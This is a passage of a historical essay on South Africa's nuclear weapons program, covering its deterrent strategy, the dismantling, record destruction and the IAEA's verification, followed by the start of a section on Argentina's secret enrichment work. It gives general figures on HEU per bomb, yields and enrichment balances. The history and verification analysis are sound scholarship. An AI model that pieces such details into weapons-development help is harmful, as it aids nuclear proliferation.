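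South Africa could not have set off a nuclear explosion that month, because the Y Plant had not yet produced any HEU. The scientists had planned a rehearsal with a core of depleted uranium, which cannot explode, and a real test in 1978. Foreign pressure stopped the rehearsal and deprived the program of its test site, but work on the devices continued.

### A deterrent aimed at Washington

In April 1978 the government adopted a three-phase strategy. In the first phase, South Africa would neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons. If Soviet-backed forces threatened its territory, it would move to the second phase and privately tell the United States or other powers about the weapons. If they still did not intervene, it would announce the weapons publicly or test one underground. Officials ruled out using the bombs in battle because they expected massive retaliation.

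With this strategy, the government tried to obtain by pressure the security guarantee that no ally would give. It named Cuban and Soviet commanders as the threat, but the signals in the second phase were meant for Washington. The plan could work only if American leaders responded to news of a South African bomb by helping South Africa. The government never tested that assumption because it never moved beyond the first phase.

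P. W. Botha, the defence minister, became prime minister later in 1978. In 1979 his government gave Armscor, the state arms company, the job of designing and building the bombs, while the nuclear scientists kept supplying HEU and theoretical physics. Armscor opened a dedicated plant near Pretoria in 1981 and finished its first device in 1982. It then completed fewer than one a year, matching the rate at which HEU was produced. Each bomb was about 1.8 metres long and 65 centimetres across. NTI estimates that each contained 50 to 60 kg of HEU and would have had a yield of 10 to 18 kilotons, and that a modified Buccaneer bomber could have carried it. Armscor did not complete a model that met its own standards for reliability and safety until August 1987.

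On 22 September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic of the kind a nuclear test produces. A panel of scientists appointed by President Jimmy Carter judged that it was probably not a nuclear explosion but did not rule one out. The CIA and the Los Alamos laboratory disagreed with the panel. Stumpf denies that it was a South African test. He says the country did not put HEU into a device until November 1979 and that its monitoring stations measured no fallout. The production dates support him, but they come from the program's own staff, and they cannot show whether Israel carried out a test, as rumoured.

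De Klerk also told parliament that South Africa had never obtained nuclear weapons technology or materials from another country, or worked with another country on nuclear weapons. His statement left out substantial foreign help with related technology. NTI records that South Africa was developing a missile with Israel. The United States had supplied the SAFARI research reactor at Pelindaba and, until the mid-1970s, its weapon-grade fuel.

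In September 1985 Botha reviewed the program and confirmed a limit of seven devices. An official committee had recommended the same number in 1979, reasoning that seven would allow for a demonstration test even if some failed. Botha also ended work on plutonium and tritium for weapons. Stumpf thinks, in retrospect, that this was possibly the first sign of the reversal, and uranium stocks offer some support for this view. *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Albright, 2015) found that by the late 1980s the country had more HEU than its weapons program needed and was diluting some of it to make power-reactor fuel. But Armscor staff kept working on more advanced designs and meant to replace the bombs with upgraded ones by 2000. In 1987 or 1988, depending on the account, a team returned to the Kalahari to check that the shafts were still usable.

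### A cheap program in few hands

Stumpf puts the total cost at less than R680 million over ten years, or about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate. The workshop summary in the Wilson Center Digital Archive gives R700 million to R800 million, less than 0.5% of the defence budget at the time. The Los Angeles Times editorial *A First in the Age of the Atom* gives $250 million. Exchange rates could explain some of the difference. Stumpf doesn't break down his total, so it is unclear how much of the Y Plant's cost he included, since the plant also made fuel for civil reactors. Even the highest figure is small for six nuclear weapons, so the budget pressure that weakened Sweden's program was probably much less important in South Africa.

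About 400 people worked on the program at any one time, and about 1,000 over its whole life. Botha set up a cabinet committee in 1978 to decide policy, and he chaired it. Its other members were the ministers of mining, foreign affairs, finance and defence, the heads of Armscor and the Atomic Energy Board (which became part of the AEC in 1982), and the top foreign affairs official, who served as secretary. Staff stored the bombs in pieces in steel vaults. Only four senior officials had access to any of the codes, and none had the full set.

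South Africa had no public debate like Sweden's, and two state bodies did nearly all the work on its leaders' orders. The head of government could therefore start, limit or end the program without asking parliament or persuading a private company.

De Klerk, the president who dismantled the weapons, may have belonged to this circle for longer than he admitted. The Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs* reported his statement that he learned of the bombs in the early 1980s, when he took charge of energy affairs. Van Wyk and Möser cite other historians who say that he bacame a member of Botha's committee, which commissioned the bombs, in 1978, when he was minister of mines.

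### The reversal

South Africa's situation began to change with the war in Angola, where its troops were fighting alongside UNITA rebels. They also occupied neighbouring Namibia. In 1987 they reached a stalemate against Angolan and Cuban forces at Cuito Cuanavale. Peace talks began in March 1988, and in July South Africa asked the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union for discussions on joining the NPT. On 22 December South Africa, Angola and Cuba signed a settlement in New York that gave Namibia its independence and required 50,000 Cuban troops to leave Angola.

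The program also had critics inside the government by then. Van Wyk and Möser found an unsigned foreign ministry memorandum of September 1988, probably by the minister, Pik Botha, or his senior official. The writer disagreed with Armscor and the AEC, which still favoured a military use of nuclear energy, and asked what target a nuclear weapon could have in the open spaces of Africa. The writer also pointed out that the policy of uncertainty had not stopped guerrilla attacks, boycotts or sanctions, and warned that the superpowers might respond to a public disclosure with pre-emptive action. The last phase of the strategy, which was supposed to draw these countries in as protectors, could then have led them to attack.

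P. W. Botha, by now state president, had a stroke in January 1989 and resigned in August. De Klerk took over and was formally elected in September. That month he told senior colleagues that South Africa could end its isolation only by dismantling both apartheid and the nuclear weapons. He later recalled that some may have disliked the idea but nobody argued hard against it. Armscor had lost interest in the bombs by then and saw a better future in satellites and conventional delivery systems.

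De Klerk asked a committee of officials from the AEC, Armscor and the Defence Force to work out how to dismantle the weapons, and the cabinet approved its plan in November. He then appointed a steering committee from the same three bodies, with Stumpf as chair. By Stumpf's account, the Y Plant closed on 1 February 1990, the day before de Klerk announced that he would legalize the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement fighting apartheid. De Klerk confirmed the instructions in writing on 26 February. The signed order is in the Wilson Center Digital Archive as *Republic of South Africa, 'Dismantling of Nuclear Weapons'* (1990).

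Dismantling began in July 1990. De Klerk chose to take the bombs apart one at a time, so South Africa kept a working deterrent until the last one was dismantled. The alternative was to remove half of every device first, which would have quickly disabled the whole arsenal. Wynand Mouton, a retired nuclear physicist who audited the process for the president, thought the slower method would also help the staff accept what they were doing. Technicians melted down the casings and recast the highly enriched uranium for storage.

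South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991. Stumpf writes in his introduction that the deterrent was "dismantled fully" before then. Later in the paper, he calls the work "essentially complete" toward the end of June and says the last HEU went back from Armscor to the AEC on the night of 5 to 6 September. Both statements can be true if "dismantled" means only that no assembled bomb remained. But de Klerk described a plan in which all the HEU would return to the AEC, and Armscor would clean up its buildings, before South Africa joined the treaty. By Stumpf's dates, the state arms company still held bomb material for the country's first eight weeks as an NPT member. The safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September, ten days after the last transfer, so IAEA inspectors did not see the material while Armscor had it.

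### Disclosure and the destruction of records

The government kept the old arsenal secret for another 20 months. Its officials pointed out that the NPT applies only from the day a country joins and does not require it to disclose past weapons. They also feared hostile treatment while the IAEA was preoccupied with the discovery of Iraq's secret program. But Washington and the ANC suspected that South Africa had hidden bomb components or HEU, and the ANC demanded a full account. De Klerk told parliament in March 1993 that such allegations were damaging the country's nuclear exports. The CIA brief *South Africa* (1993), written the day after the speech, described it as an attempt to end scrutiny at home and abroad.

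By then little of the program remained on paper, because the dismantling order had covered documents as well as hardware. Retrieving all the technical drawings took much longer than taking the bombs apart. Barletta and Ellington record that officials destroyed the last policy documents on 24 March 1993, the day of de Klerk's speech. Officials kept the plant's operating records and the accounts of nuclear material, which IAEA inspectors later used to check South Africa's declaration.

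Destroying the blueprints made it harder for anyone to rebuild or sell the design. There was no comparable safety reason to destroy the minutes and memoranda that recorded why ministers wanted the bomb and why they gave it up. The destruction was also part of a wider purge of government records. In 1992 de Klerk authorized the intelligence service to burn 44 tonnes of incriminating files, according to *apartheid guns and money a tale of profit*, a book review in The Round Table. Historians can reconstruct the program's uranium production far better than its leaders' reasoning, for which they rely on foreign archives, scattered South African files and interviews given long after the event.

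### Why de Klerk gave up the bombs

Participants, including de Klerk and Stumpf, most often say that the threat disappeared. The Angolan settlement did remove the Cuban forces on which the 1978 strategy was based. But nobody ordered a halt in the nine months after the settlement, though Botha's illness may explain some of that delay. De Klerk also cited the fall of the Berlin Wall, but that came in November 1989, after he had told his colleagues what he intended to do. In a 2017 interview with the historian Robin Möser, he recalled that the changed situation "robbed those who might have been against my decision" of arguments for keeping the weapons. On that account, peace helped him overcome resistance to a choice he had already made for other reasons.

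The wish to end isolation explains the timing better, because it connects giving up the bombs to the rest of de Klerk's program. He recalled Pik Botha advising him that, to improve relations with the world, South Africa would have to release Nelson Mandela, the imprisoned ANC leader, and give up its nuclear weapons to join the NPT. This recollection may be self-serving, but the foreign ministry memorandum of 1988 shows that the argument was circulating before de Klerk took office. It argued that national pride would gain more from becoming a respected member of the international community. Some rewards followed quickly. South Africa returned to the IAEA's General Conference in September 1991 after 12 years away, and the United States lifted its nuclear sanctions.

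American pressure had more to do with South Africa joining the NPT than with its decision to give up the bombs. *Disarming Apartheid* (Möser 2024), the main recent archival study, draws on South African files and interviews with de Klerk and other decision-makers. According to a review of the book (MacKinnon 2025, *Robin E. Möser. Disarming Apartheid*), Möser found that the government wanted neighbouring states to join the treaty first, so that it could present its own accession as a political win. The United States and the Soviet Union together pressed those neighbours to sign. Fear of a backlash from white conservatives also delayed South Africa's signature. These findings help explain why the country joined in July 1991, but the cabinet had decided to destroy the weapons 20 months earlier.

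The dismantling also does not look like part of a bargain with Washington. Niel Barnard, then head of the National Intelligence Service, told Möser that he and others drew up a "wish list" of what Western governments should give South Africa in return for joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but nobody passed it on to the Americans or the British.

The most disputed explanation is that white leaders did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a Black government. De Klerk never gave this as a reason. Stumpf said he never had the impression that de Klerk feared the ANC would act irresponsibly with the bombs. Möser allows that some in the security establishment may have worried about this, but MacKinnon reports finding no evidence in the archives or his interviews that it was a motive.

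Other evidence makes this harder to dismiss. Barnard has said elsewhere that keeping the weapons from the ANC was "an important reason" for dismantling them, and that he worried about Mandela's closeness to the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi. Van Wyk and Möser's own article cites a foreign ministry note on a lunch with AEC officials on 14 November 1989, the month of the cabinet decision. According to the note, the AEC wanted South Africa to join the NPT as soon as possible because of a possible ANC takeover. The note was written at the time, but it records the AEC's view on when to join the treaty, so it does not establish what the president thought.

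Stumpf's denial is also narrower than it seems. He added that the transfer of power from a white minority to a Black majority was already complicated, and asked how anyone would have handed over the bombs. He doubted that the world would have accepted Mandela having nuclear weapons. A president could want to avoid that problem without believing that Mandela would misuse the weapons, and getting rid of them before negotiations began would have solved it. The wish to end isolation and the wish to avoid handing over the bombs both followed from de Klerk's decision to negotiate an end to white rule.

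We cannot tell from the archives how much each wish counted, because officials destroyed the policy files most likely to mention either. The evidence is stronger that de Klerk himself acted to end South Africa's isolation. Some of his officials were certainly concerned about the succession, and this probably made the decision easier. MacKinnon criticizes Möser for making little use of ANC sources, which might show what the movement knew at the time. The ANC's stated position gave little reason for alarm, since it said it had always opposed the weapons program and would oppose having nuclear weapons once in government, as Green Left's *ANC demands full truth on nuclear weapons* reported.

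### Did the American fuel cut-offs backfire?

Stumpf thinks American pressure in the 1970s probably pushed South Africa toward "full proliferation" and lost Washington what little influence it had. In 1976 the United States stopped supplying fuel for the SAFARI reactor, although the reactor was under IAEA safeguards, and kept South Africa's advance payment until 1981. A 1978 US law then barred nuclear exports to countries outside the NPT. The electricity company Eskom had paid to have uranium enriched in the United States for its new power station at Koeberg, near Cape Town. The American government refused to let the enriched uranium leave for France, where a manufacturer was to turn it into fuel, and still held Eskom liable for the enrichment bill.

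The dates do not support the stronger part of this claim. Construction of the Y Plant began in 1971, and Vorster approved the explosive and its test site in 1974. By 1976 the design team was testing a full-scale gun device with natural uranium. The Y Plant had also produced its first HEU before the three-phase strategy existed. The cut-offs may have strengthened the case for a deterrent among ministers who already felt abandoned, but the program was well under way before the first cut-off. Washington also still had some influence after 1976, since American and Soviet pressure closed the Kalahari site in 1977.

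Stumpf's claims about enrichment and the NPT are better supported. After 1976 the Y Plant made fuel for SAFARI, and South Africa built a much larger plant to supply Koeberg. The cut-offs gave the enrichment program a civil purpose that its managers could defend in public, and de Klerk was still defending it that way in 1993. The cut-offs also convinced the government that signing the NPT would bring no benefit while apartheid lasted. Möser, as MacKinnon summarizes him, similarly finds that sanctions over apartheid would have cancelled the nuclear benefits of joining. Washington had offered Sweden cheap fuel with conditions, but it withdrew South Africa's supplies without offering terms that Botha's government would accept. Isolation became a reason to disarm only when a president was also willing to end apartheid.

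### What South Africa kept

De Klerk told parliament that the money had not been wasted, because the enrichment technology and the uranium remained valuable. But the large enrichment plant closed in March 1995 because it could not compete in an oversupplied market. The people who had built the bombs still knew how, but a 1993 law made it a crime for any South African to help develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

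The HEU was a more lasting asset. Albright estimates that the Y Plant produced about 990 kg, of which 385 kg went into the cores of the six bombs and the unfinished seventh. South Africa planned to use its stock in the SAFARI reactor to make medical isotopes, and became one of the world's leading suppliers of molybdenum-99, which hospitals use in diagnostic scans. The reactor switched to low-enriched fuel in 2009, which removed much of the civilian reason for keeping the HEU, although some isotope production probably still used it in 2014.

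Albright estimated that South Africa had 700 to 750 kg of HEU at the end of 2014. Most of it had already been irradiated in the reactor, but 220 to 250 kg was unirradiated and enriched to 80% or 90%. That is seven to nine of the IAEA's significant quantities, or enough for about four bombs of the original design. Albright's figure appears to be the latest public estimate for South Africa. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) gives no separate figure for the country, but estimates that all non-nuclear-weapon states together had about 4 tonnes of unirradiated HEU at the start of 2025, all of it under safeguards.

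The United States has long wanted South Africa to give up its highly enriched uranium (HEU). By 2015 the two governments had disagreed about this for almost two decades, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Fate of South Africa’s Nuclear Material* (2015). An undated parliamentary reply published by People's Assembly confirmed that South Africa had neither diluted the HEU nor sent it to the United States, and that the IAEA monitors it remotely around the clock. In August 2024 the responsible minister, Gwede Mantashe, again confirmed that the country had the stockpile but treated its enrichment level as classified, according to Bloomberg's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024).

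The civil industry is trying to grow again. Koeberg supplies about 5% of the country's electricity, and the government's current plan adds 5.2 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2039, at an estimated cost of R2.23 trillion (Business Day, *Kgosientsho Ramokgopa gives assurances on nuclear procurement*, 2026). The government also wants to produce nuclear fuel again (Slabbert, *Ramokgopa to publish science-based case for new nuclear reactors*, 2026). In October 2026 the state nuclear company, Necsa, and a subsidiary of the American-listed firm ASP Isotopes announced a joint venture to make high-assay low-enriched uranium, a reactor fuel that can be enriched to just below the HEU threshold. They plan to build the plant at Pelindaba (World Nuclear News, *Joint venture to produce HALEU in South Africa*, 2026), where South Africa stores what is left of its bomb material.

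## How inspectors checked South Africa's declaration

When South Africa joined the NPT, it had several hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium (HEU), a closed plant that had made it, and a long history of secrecy. Other governments had to decide whether to believe that it had declared everything. The same difficulty arises in confirming that any secret program has ended, because the people who ran it know far more than the people checking. In September 1991 the IAEA's General Conference asked the agency's head, Hans Blix, to verify that South Africa's inventory of nuclear installations and material was complete.

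### The first declaration

South Africa submitted its inventory on 30 October 1991. The inventory included the HEU that technicians had already removed from the bombs, melted down and recast, but it did not mention the bombs. Inspectors arrived in November, and Blix appointed a team of senior safeguards staff to check whether the inventory was complete. Stumpf, the head of the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), says his government gave them a standing invitation to visit "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason".

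The inspectors saw every place they asked to see, but their hosts did not always explain what they were looking at. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the first report on the investigation, describes a visit to Vastrap in the Kalahari, which the team requested after receiving information about the site. The inspectors found a corrugated-metal building about 20 metres wide on a concrete floor, which their hosts said the air force used for storage and as a workshop. They took environmental samples and reported no evidence that anyone had tested nuclear explosives there. South Africa had in fact never carried out its planned test. But Stumpf later wrote that a corrugated-iron shed stood over one of the two test shafts, so the inspectors had very probably been standing above that shaft.

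The AEC also gave an incomplete account of Building 5000, an abandoned building at Pelindaba. It said its reactor designers had used the building for experiments with chain reactions. It did not mention that, according to Barletta and Ellington, scientists had tested a gun-type device there in the late 1970s and briefly brought HEU to the point of a chain reaction.

In September 1992 the team reported that it had found no evidence of missing facilities or material. It did not mention a weapons program, though its members had good reason to suspect one. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an undated transcript from PNNL, an American government laboratory, records former inspectors discussing the case. The head of the team recalled that South Africa had far more HEU than its research reactor could explain, and said the inspectors would have had to disclose the program themselves if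 de Klerk had not.

The 1992 report also warned that the team had found a mismatch between the amount of U-235 that had gone into each of the two enrichment plants and the amount that had come out.

### The material balance

An enrichment plant sorts uranium atoms without creating or destroying them. All the U-235 fed into it must end up in the enriched product, in the depleted uranium that the plant rejects (known as tails), or in losses such as leaks, waste and deposits in the pipes. As an equation:

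F·f = P·p + T·t + W

F, P and T are the masses of uranium in the feed, the product and the tails. Lowercase f, p and t are the share of U-235 in each, and W is the mass of U-235 lost. If the two sides of the equation differ, either the measurements are wrong or someone has removed material.

Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, applied this balance to the Y Plant, the pilot plant that made all of South Africa's HEU. He used enrichment figures that the AEC had made public and a figure for the mass of tails from sources he did not name. The table lists his figures for the tails and Albright's later estimate of the HEU. The last column is the product of the other two.

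| Y Plant output | Uranium | Average share of U-235 | U-235 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | 370,643 kg | 0.456% | about 1,690 kg |
| HEU | about 990 kg | 68% | about 670 kg |

The tails held about two and a half times as much U-235 as the HEU, spread very thinly through a much larger mass. Since the total mass of uranium must balance too, an inspector can estimate the U-235 in the product from the tails alone, leaving out losses:

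P·p ≈ T × (f − t) = 370,643 kg × (0.711% − 0.456%) ≈ 945 kg

Cochran treats this as an upper limit for the U-235 in the HEU. The plant also made some low-enriched reactor fuel, and each time it started up, it produced tails before any product.

An error of just 0.01 percentage points in the enrichment of the tails changes this estimate by 37 kg of U-235, well above the 25 kg that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity. The AEC's uncertainty was seven times larger, at 0.071 points. Statisticians usually double the uncertainty to get a margin of about 95% confidence. Here that margin is 526 kg of U-235, roughly the amount in eleven South African bombs, so the calculation could not reveal that one bomb's worth was missing.

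South Africa had measured its HEU carefully because it was valuable, but had taken less care with the depleted uranium (the tails), which was worth very little. Stumpf says that the tails filled more than 270 cylinders (Cochran says about 600), and that nobody had mixed their contents to make them uniform or analysed them accurately enough for safeguards. According to Cochran, operators had filled the cylinders in layers while the enrichment of the tails varied between 0.2% and 0.6%. A sample from one layer was therefore a poor guide to the rest of the cylinder. The plant's managers had also been unwilling to interrupt production to measure the uranium still in the equipment.

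The discrepancy inspectors found was smaller than this margin. The AEC said publicly that the 526 kg was more than five times the real discrepancy, which puts the discrepancy at no more than about 105 kg of U-235. Cochran infers that South Africa had declared less HEU than the balance predicted. A shortfall of 105 kg would have been enough for about two bombs. Either poor measurement or hidden bomb material could explain a shortfall of that size, so the inspectors needed other evidence to tell which it was.

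### Fifteen years of operating records

The best evidence was in the Y Plant's records. Safeguards agreements require operators to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. The government first offered the Y Plant's operating records. The team decided these were not enough and obtained accounts for both enrichment plants, a history of uranium imports and figures for the Y Plant's electricity use since 1980.

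The team could use these documents to estimate production without relying on the tails. The amount of HEU a plant can make depends on how many of its stages are running, how well they work and how long they run. The inspectors examined thousands of records and paid special attention to periods when output had risen or fallen. Full power use during a supposed shutdown, for example, would have suggested secret production. The inspectors concluded that the records agreed with each other and with the declared output.

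Convincing forgeries would have defeated this method. In the transcript from PNNL, the team's head recalled giving samples of the records to the FBI and agencies in other countries, which dated them independently and reached the same result. A colleague who had reconstructed the plant's operations with a hand calculator said he never doubted the records, because he had come to recognize the habits of the people who wrote them. These are informal recollections, and neither of the IAEA's two reports mentions the dating tests. But forgery was also unlikely because operators wrote most of the records when South Africa had no plans to let inspectors into the plant, so they had little reason to falsify them.

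However, the AEC would not name the countries that had sold it uranium without safeguards, and it withheld the shipping documents, so the team had to check those imports against South Africa's own accounts.

After the 1992 report, team members made four more visits to work on the discrepancy. They re-examined particular periods of operation and shutdown, and the AEC supplied technical reports on chemical losses specific to the plant's gas mixture and building materials. In the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the team said these explanations had substantially reduced the Y Plant discrepancy. Neither IAEA report gives the size of the discrepancy before or after the reduction, so outsiders cannot judge how much of it the explanations removed.

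The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, by Olli Heinonen, says instead that the figures came to agree because the IAEA added previously unreported HEU from the weapons program. This is hard to reconcile with the IAEA's findings that the HEU from the weapons program was already under safeguards in September 1991 and that the original declaration was consistent with what the plant could have produced.

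### Checking bombs that no longer existed

Two members of the team happened to be at the AEC on 24 March 1993, when de Klerk told parliament about the bombs. They visited some of the main weapons facilities the next day. Besides accounting for uranium, the inspectors now had to establish what the program had done, whether South Africa had destroyed the weapon parts, and whether the buildings and machines were now used for other work. The CIA noted at the time that the IAEA had never been asked to verify the dismantling of nuclear explosives and might need outside expertise. Weapons specialists joined the team, which made three more visits between April and August.

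The most important check was an audit of the HEU that had passed between the AEC and Armscor, the state arms company. Each had kept its own accounts, and the dismantling records were detailed enough for inspectors to match the two sets. They concluded that all the HEU supplied for weapons had returned to the AEC by the time safeguards began. Albright later estimated that the weapons program had received about 478 kg. Apart from the uranium in the bomb cores, about 88 kg became scrap that the AEC recycled, and about 6 kg was lost, which is well below one significant quantity.

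Records of the other bomb parts were less complete. Armscor had kept some destroyed or partly destroyed components, along with log books of how workers had built each bomb. Inspectors compared the identification numbers on the parts with the log books and with brief handwritten lists made during dismantling, and the numbers matched. But there were no dismantling records for the first device, built only for a demonstration test, or for the experimental models. The staff also hadn't recorded how much natural and depleted uranium the program had used, because they had regarded it as ordinary metal.

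South Africa also restricted who could see the bomb designs. The team's head recalled that he could examine the most sensitive records with one colleague of his choice. The papers were in Afrikaans, which he could not read, so he chose a Norwegian who had lived in a Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. They spent about four days in a vault cross-checking the papers.

Other inspectors went to the places where the bombs had been designed, built, tested or stored. These included a disused coal mine that had held the first device, and new laboratories, almost finished when the program ended, that were intended for more advanced weapons. The team also chose sites that South Africa had not listed, and got into all of them. At Armscor's former bomb plant, the area for working uranium was gone, and the machine tools were available for commercial use. Inspectors had destroyed such equipment in Iraq, but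 in South Africa they let other facilities take it over and went back to check how it was being used.

Between 26 and 30 July 1993, workers filled the test shafts at Vastrap with sand and plugged them with reinforced concrete at several levels while inspectors watched. The IAEA and South Africa had agreed that reopening the shafts should be harder or more expensive than digging new ones.

The inspectors also compiled a history of the program from documents and interviews. It puts the change from a peaceful explosive to a limited deterrent in 1974, as de Klerk did, rather than in 1977, as Stumpf did. According to Barletta and Ellington, *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), written by three IAEA officials who had worked on the case, gives the same date. Since the inspectors had talked to staff at both the AEC and Armscor, their agreement with de Klerk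 is further evidence against the later date.

### Burning the remaining records

Officials had destroyed most of the technical documents before the specialists arrived. South African History Online puts the number destroyed at about 12,000. According to the IAEA's chronology, the president ordered the last round of destruction on 17 March 1993, and officials finished it on 23 March, the day before he invited inspectors to examine the program.

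Giving the remaining bomb designs to the IAEA for safekeeping would also have carried risks. The CIA pointed out that Iran and Libya were IAEA members, and that sensitive findings would need tighter security than the IAEA normally used.

The inspectors themselves asked South Africa to destroy more, namely any part, photograph or drawing that could reveal the dimensions of the uranium core or make a bomb easier to design. A part would count as destroyed only if nobody could recognize it, measure it, or restore it faster or more cheaply than making a new one. The inspectors recommended keeping the archive for three months in case of further questions, then destroying it too. The team's head recalled loading the papers onto trucks, taking them into the desert and burning them. His own notes went into a safe at the IAEA.

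As a result, nobody can fully repeat the inspection. Later researchers cannot compare the parts with the log books and must trust the few people who did. The team's head acknowledged that the fire did not rule out surviving copies. In *South Africa Nuclear Weapons and Secrecy*, Harris lists open questions, including whether Armscor was preparing warheads for missiles and what environmental damage the program did. He takes the danger of spreading weapons knowledge seriously but argues that it cannot justify withholding everything.

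### The verdict of September 1993

After nearly two years, the IAEA reported that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the HEU South Africa had declared matched what the Y Plant could have produced. It had found no sign that usable weapon components remained, and had no information pointing to undeclared facilities. In a General Conference resolution, the IAEA's members took note of the report and asked South Africa to continue its policy of full transparency. That was more reserved than the positive verdict Stumpf describes.

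The finding on HEU was strong because several kinds of evidence supported it. To hide enough for a bomb, South Africa would have had to make the false figure fit the plant's daily operation, the electricity records and the accounts of two organizations. Inspectors could not rule out that a smaller amount was missing, because the measurements were too poor. The evidence against a second, secret enrichment plant was also weaker. South Africa could have supplied one with uranium from its own mines, and the Y Plant's records would not have revealed it. To check for such a plant, the IAEA depended on visits, environmental samples and any information other governments passed on.

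Some of the accounting was also unfinished. The team had given lower priority to the discrepancy at the larger enrichment plant, which made low-enriched fuel for power reactors, and was only then starting to examine it. Inspectors also had to measure traces of HEU in thousands of waste drums at Pelindaba. The drums stood on a hill with many snakes, including cobras, which made it hard to take a properly random sample. According to Albright, this work took years and slightly increased the declared stock. The increase was too small to change the verdict.

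South Africa adopted the IAEA's stronger inspection protocol in 2002. According to the Belfer Center, the agency did not reach its broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use, until its statement for 2010. That was 19 years after the first declaration.

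## Argentina and Brazil: two nuclear programs under military rule

Argentina and Brazil never admitted to a weapons program, and historians still disagree about whether either had one. South Africa eventually admitted that it had built bombs, which gave inspectors an account to check against its uranium records. Argentina and Brazil both began enriching uranium in secret under military rule, which ended in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. A single commission did nearly all of Argentina's nuclear work, while Brazil's navy, army and air force each ran their own projects. This made it much harder for a civilian president in Brazil to find out what was going on or to stop it.

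### Argentina's atomic energy commission

Argentina's National Atomic Energy Commission (CNEA) was unusually stable in a country where governments often fell. Oscar Quihillalt led it from 1955 to 1973, and Admiral Carlos Castro Madero from 1976 until the end of military rule. *Parallel Power Play* (Dunlap, 2017), a history of both countries' programs, shows that CNEA had also set its main goals before the coup of March 1976. Its plan for 1975 to 1985 called for five power reactors and a complete fuel industry, at a cost of about $5.5 billion. The junta kept these goals and gave CNEA more money.

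CNEA was officially civilian but had close ties to the navy. An admiral headed it, and a naval captain was its director of planning. Even so, on the day of the coup another naval captain had nine employees marched out of headquarters at gunpoint. They were experts in reprocessing and plutonium, and they were interrogated and tortured aboard a ship for 20 days. In all, 25 members of CNEA were kidnapped under the regime, and 15 remain on the list of the disappeared. Former colleagues disagree about whether Castro Madero tried to protect his staff. The treatment of the plutonium experts suggests that the junta was not in a hurry to make a plutonium bomb.

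Like Sweden, Argentina chose reactors that run on natural uranium and heavy water. It had its own uranium, and CNEA's planners thought enrichment was beyond the country's means. They expected heavy water to be easier to buy than enriched fuel. Siemens built the first power reactor, Atucha I, which started up in 1974. The Canadian state company AECL won the contract for the second, at Embalse.

India's nuclear test in May 1974 upset this plan, because India had made its plutonium in a heavy-water reactor from Canada. By the end of 1976 Canada was insisting that Argentina join the NPT and accept inspection of all its nuclear work. Under American pressure, Canada also withheld heavy water for Embalse. In November 1977 the US secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, came to Buenos Aires to urge Argentina to ratify the Tlatelolco treaty. Castro Madero offered to do so if the United States would sell Argentina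 heavy water.

The junta then spent heavily to keep its nuclear program independent. AECL had offered another reactor and a heavy-water plant for about what a German company was charging for a reactor alone, but the Canadian government wanted strict safeguards. Argentina bought the German reactor and ordered the heavy-water plant from a Swiss company, Sulzer, because the Swiss government asked for safeguards only on the plant itself. The plant eventually cost about $1 billion and produced no heavy water until 1994. The junta had also come to see Canada as an unreliable supplier, so avoiding inspectors was not its only motive.

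CNEA also wanted to reprocess used fuel. Its technicians had separated plutonium in 1969, and in February 1979 work began on a pilot plant at Ezeiza, near Buenos Aires. Castro Madero defended reprocessing as energy policy, arguing that by 2000 the plutonium in Argentina's used fuel could supply as much energy as all the country's reserves of fossil fuels and uranium. Foreign suppliers worried because the plutonium could also be used in bombs.

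### The secret plant at Pilcaniyeu

Argentina's power reactors did not need enriched uranium, so a secret enrichment plant looked suspicious, but CNEA had a civil use for one. In November 1977 it had agreed to build a research reactor for Peru, and such reactors needed enriched fuel, which Argentina had to import. In March 1978 the American export law that also cut off South Africa put this supply at risk, and CNEA officials proposed the plant three months later. The law probably affected the timing more than the goal, since the plan for a complete fuel industry was already several years old.

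A planning memorandum that Dunlap quotes gave two reasons for the plant. It would make fuel for research reactors, and it would give the country "the capacity for international negotiation in an area sensitive for national security". The second reason comes close to describing a weapons option, since a government can bargain with the ability to enrich uranium without deciding to build a bomb.

CNEA worked with INVAP, a state-owned technology company. They began at a small test site near Bariloche and moved in 1980 to Pilcaniyeu, a remote hamlet farther east. They chose gaseous diffusion, in which pumps force uranium gas through membranes with tiny pores. Molecules containing U-235 are slightly lighter and pass through a little more easily, so each stage enriches the gas only slightly and a plant needs many stages in series. The United States had published some of the basic theory but kept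 the practical details secret, so the Argentines had to develop their own membranes and seals.

The 1979 design had two linked series of stages. The first would enrich natural uranium to 3%, and the second would enrich some of that product to 20%, the bottom of the HEU range, making 50 kg a year. Each year's output would contain 10 kg of U-235, so the plant would have needed two and a half years to produce the 25 kg that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity. The uranium would still have needed further enrichment to be of much use in a bomb. The design suited research-reactor fuel well, but the founding document allowed for up to ten times as much output, and a later government could have added more stages. In 1982, the year a British nuclear submarine sank the cruiser *General Belgrano* in the Falklands War, CNEA's leaders decided that the plant should also supply fuel for an Argentine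 nuclear submarine.

The equipment worked badly at first. A laboratory-scale unit produced one gram of enriched uranium in February 1981. In January 1983 Eduardo Santos, who ran the full-scale test unit, noted that it was "leaking like a sieve", and six months later he noted that everything was breaking. In the last test of 1983, from 10 to 18 November, technicians aimed to enrich uranium from its natural 0.711% to 0.80%, but reached 0.781%.

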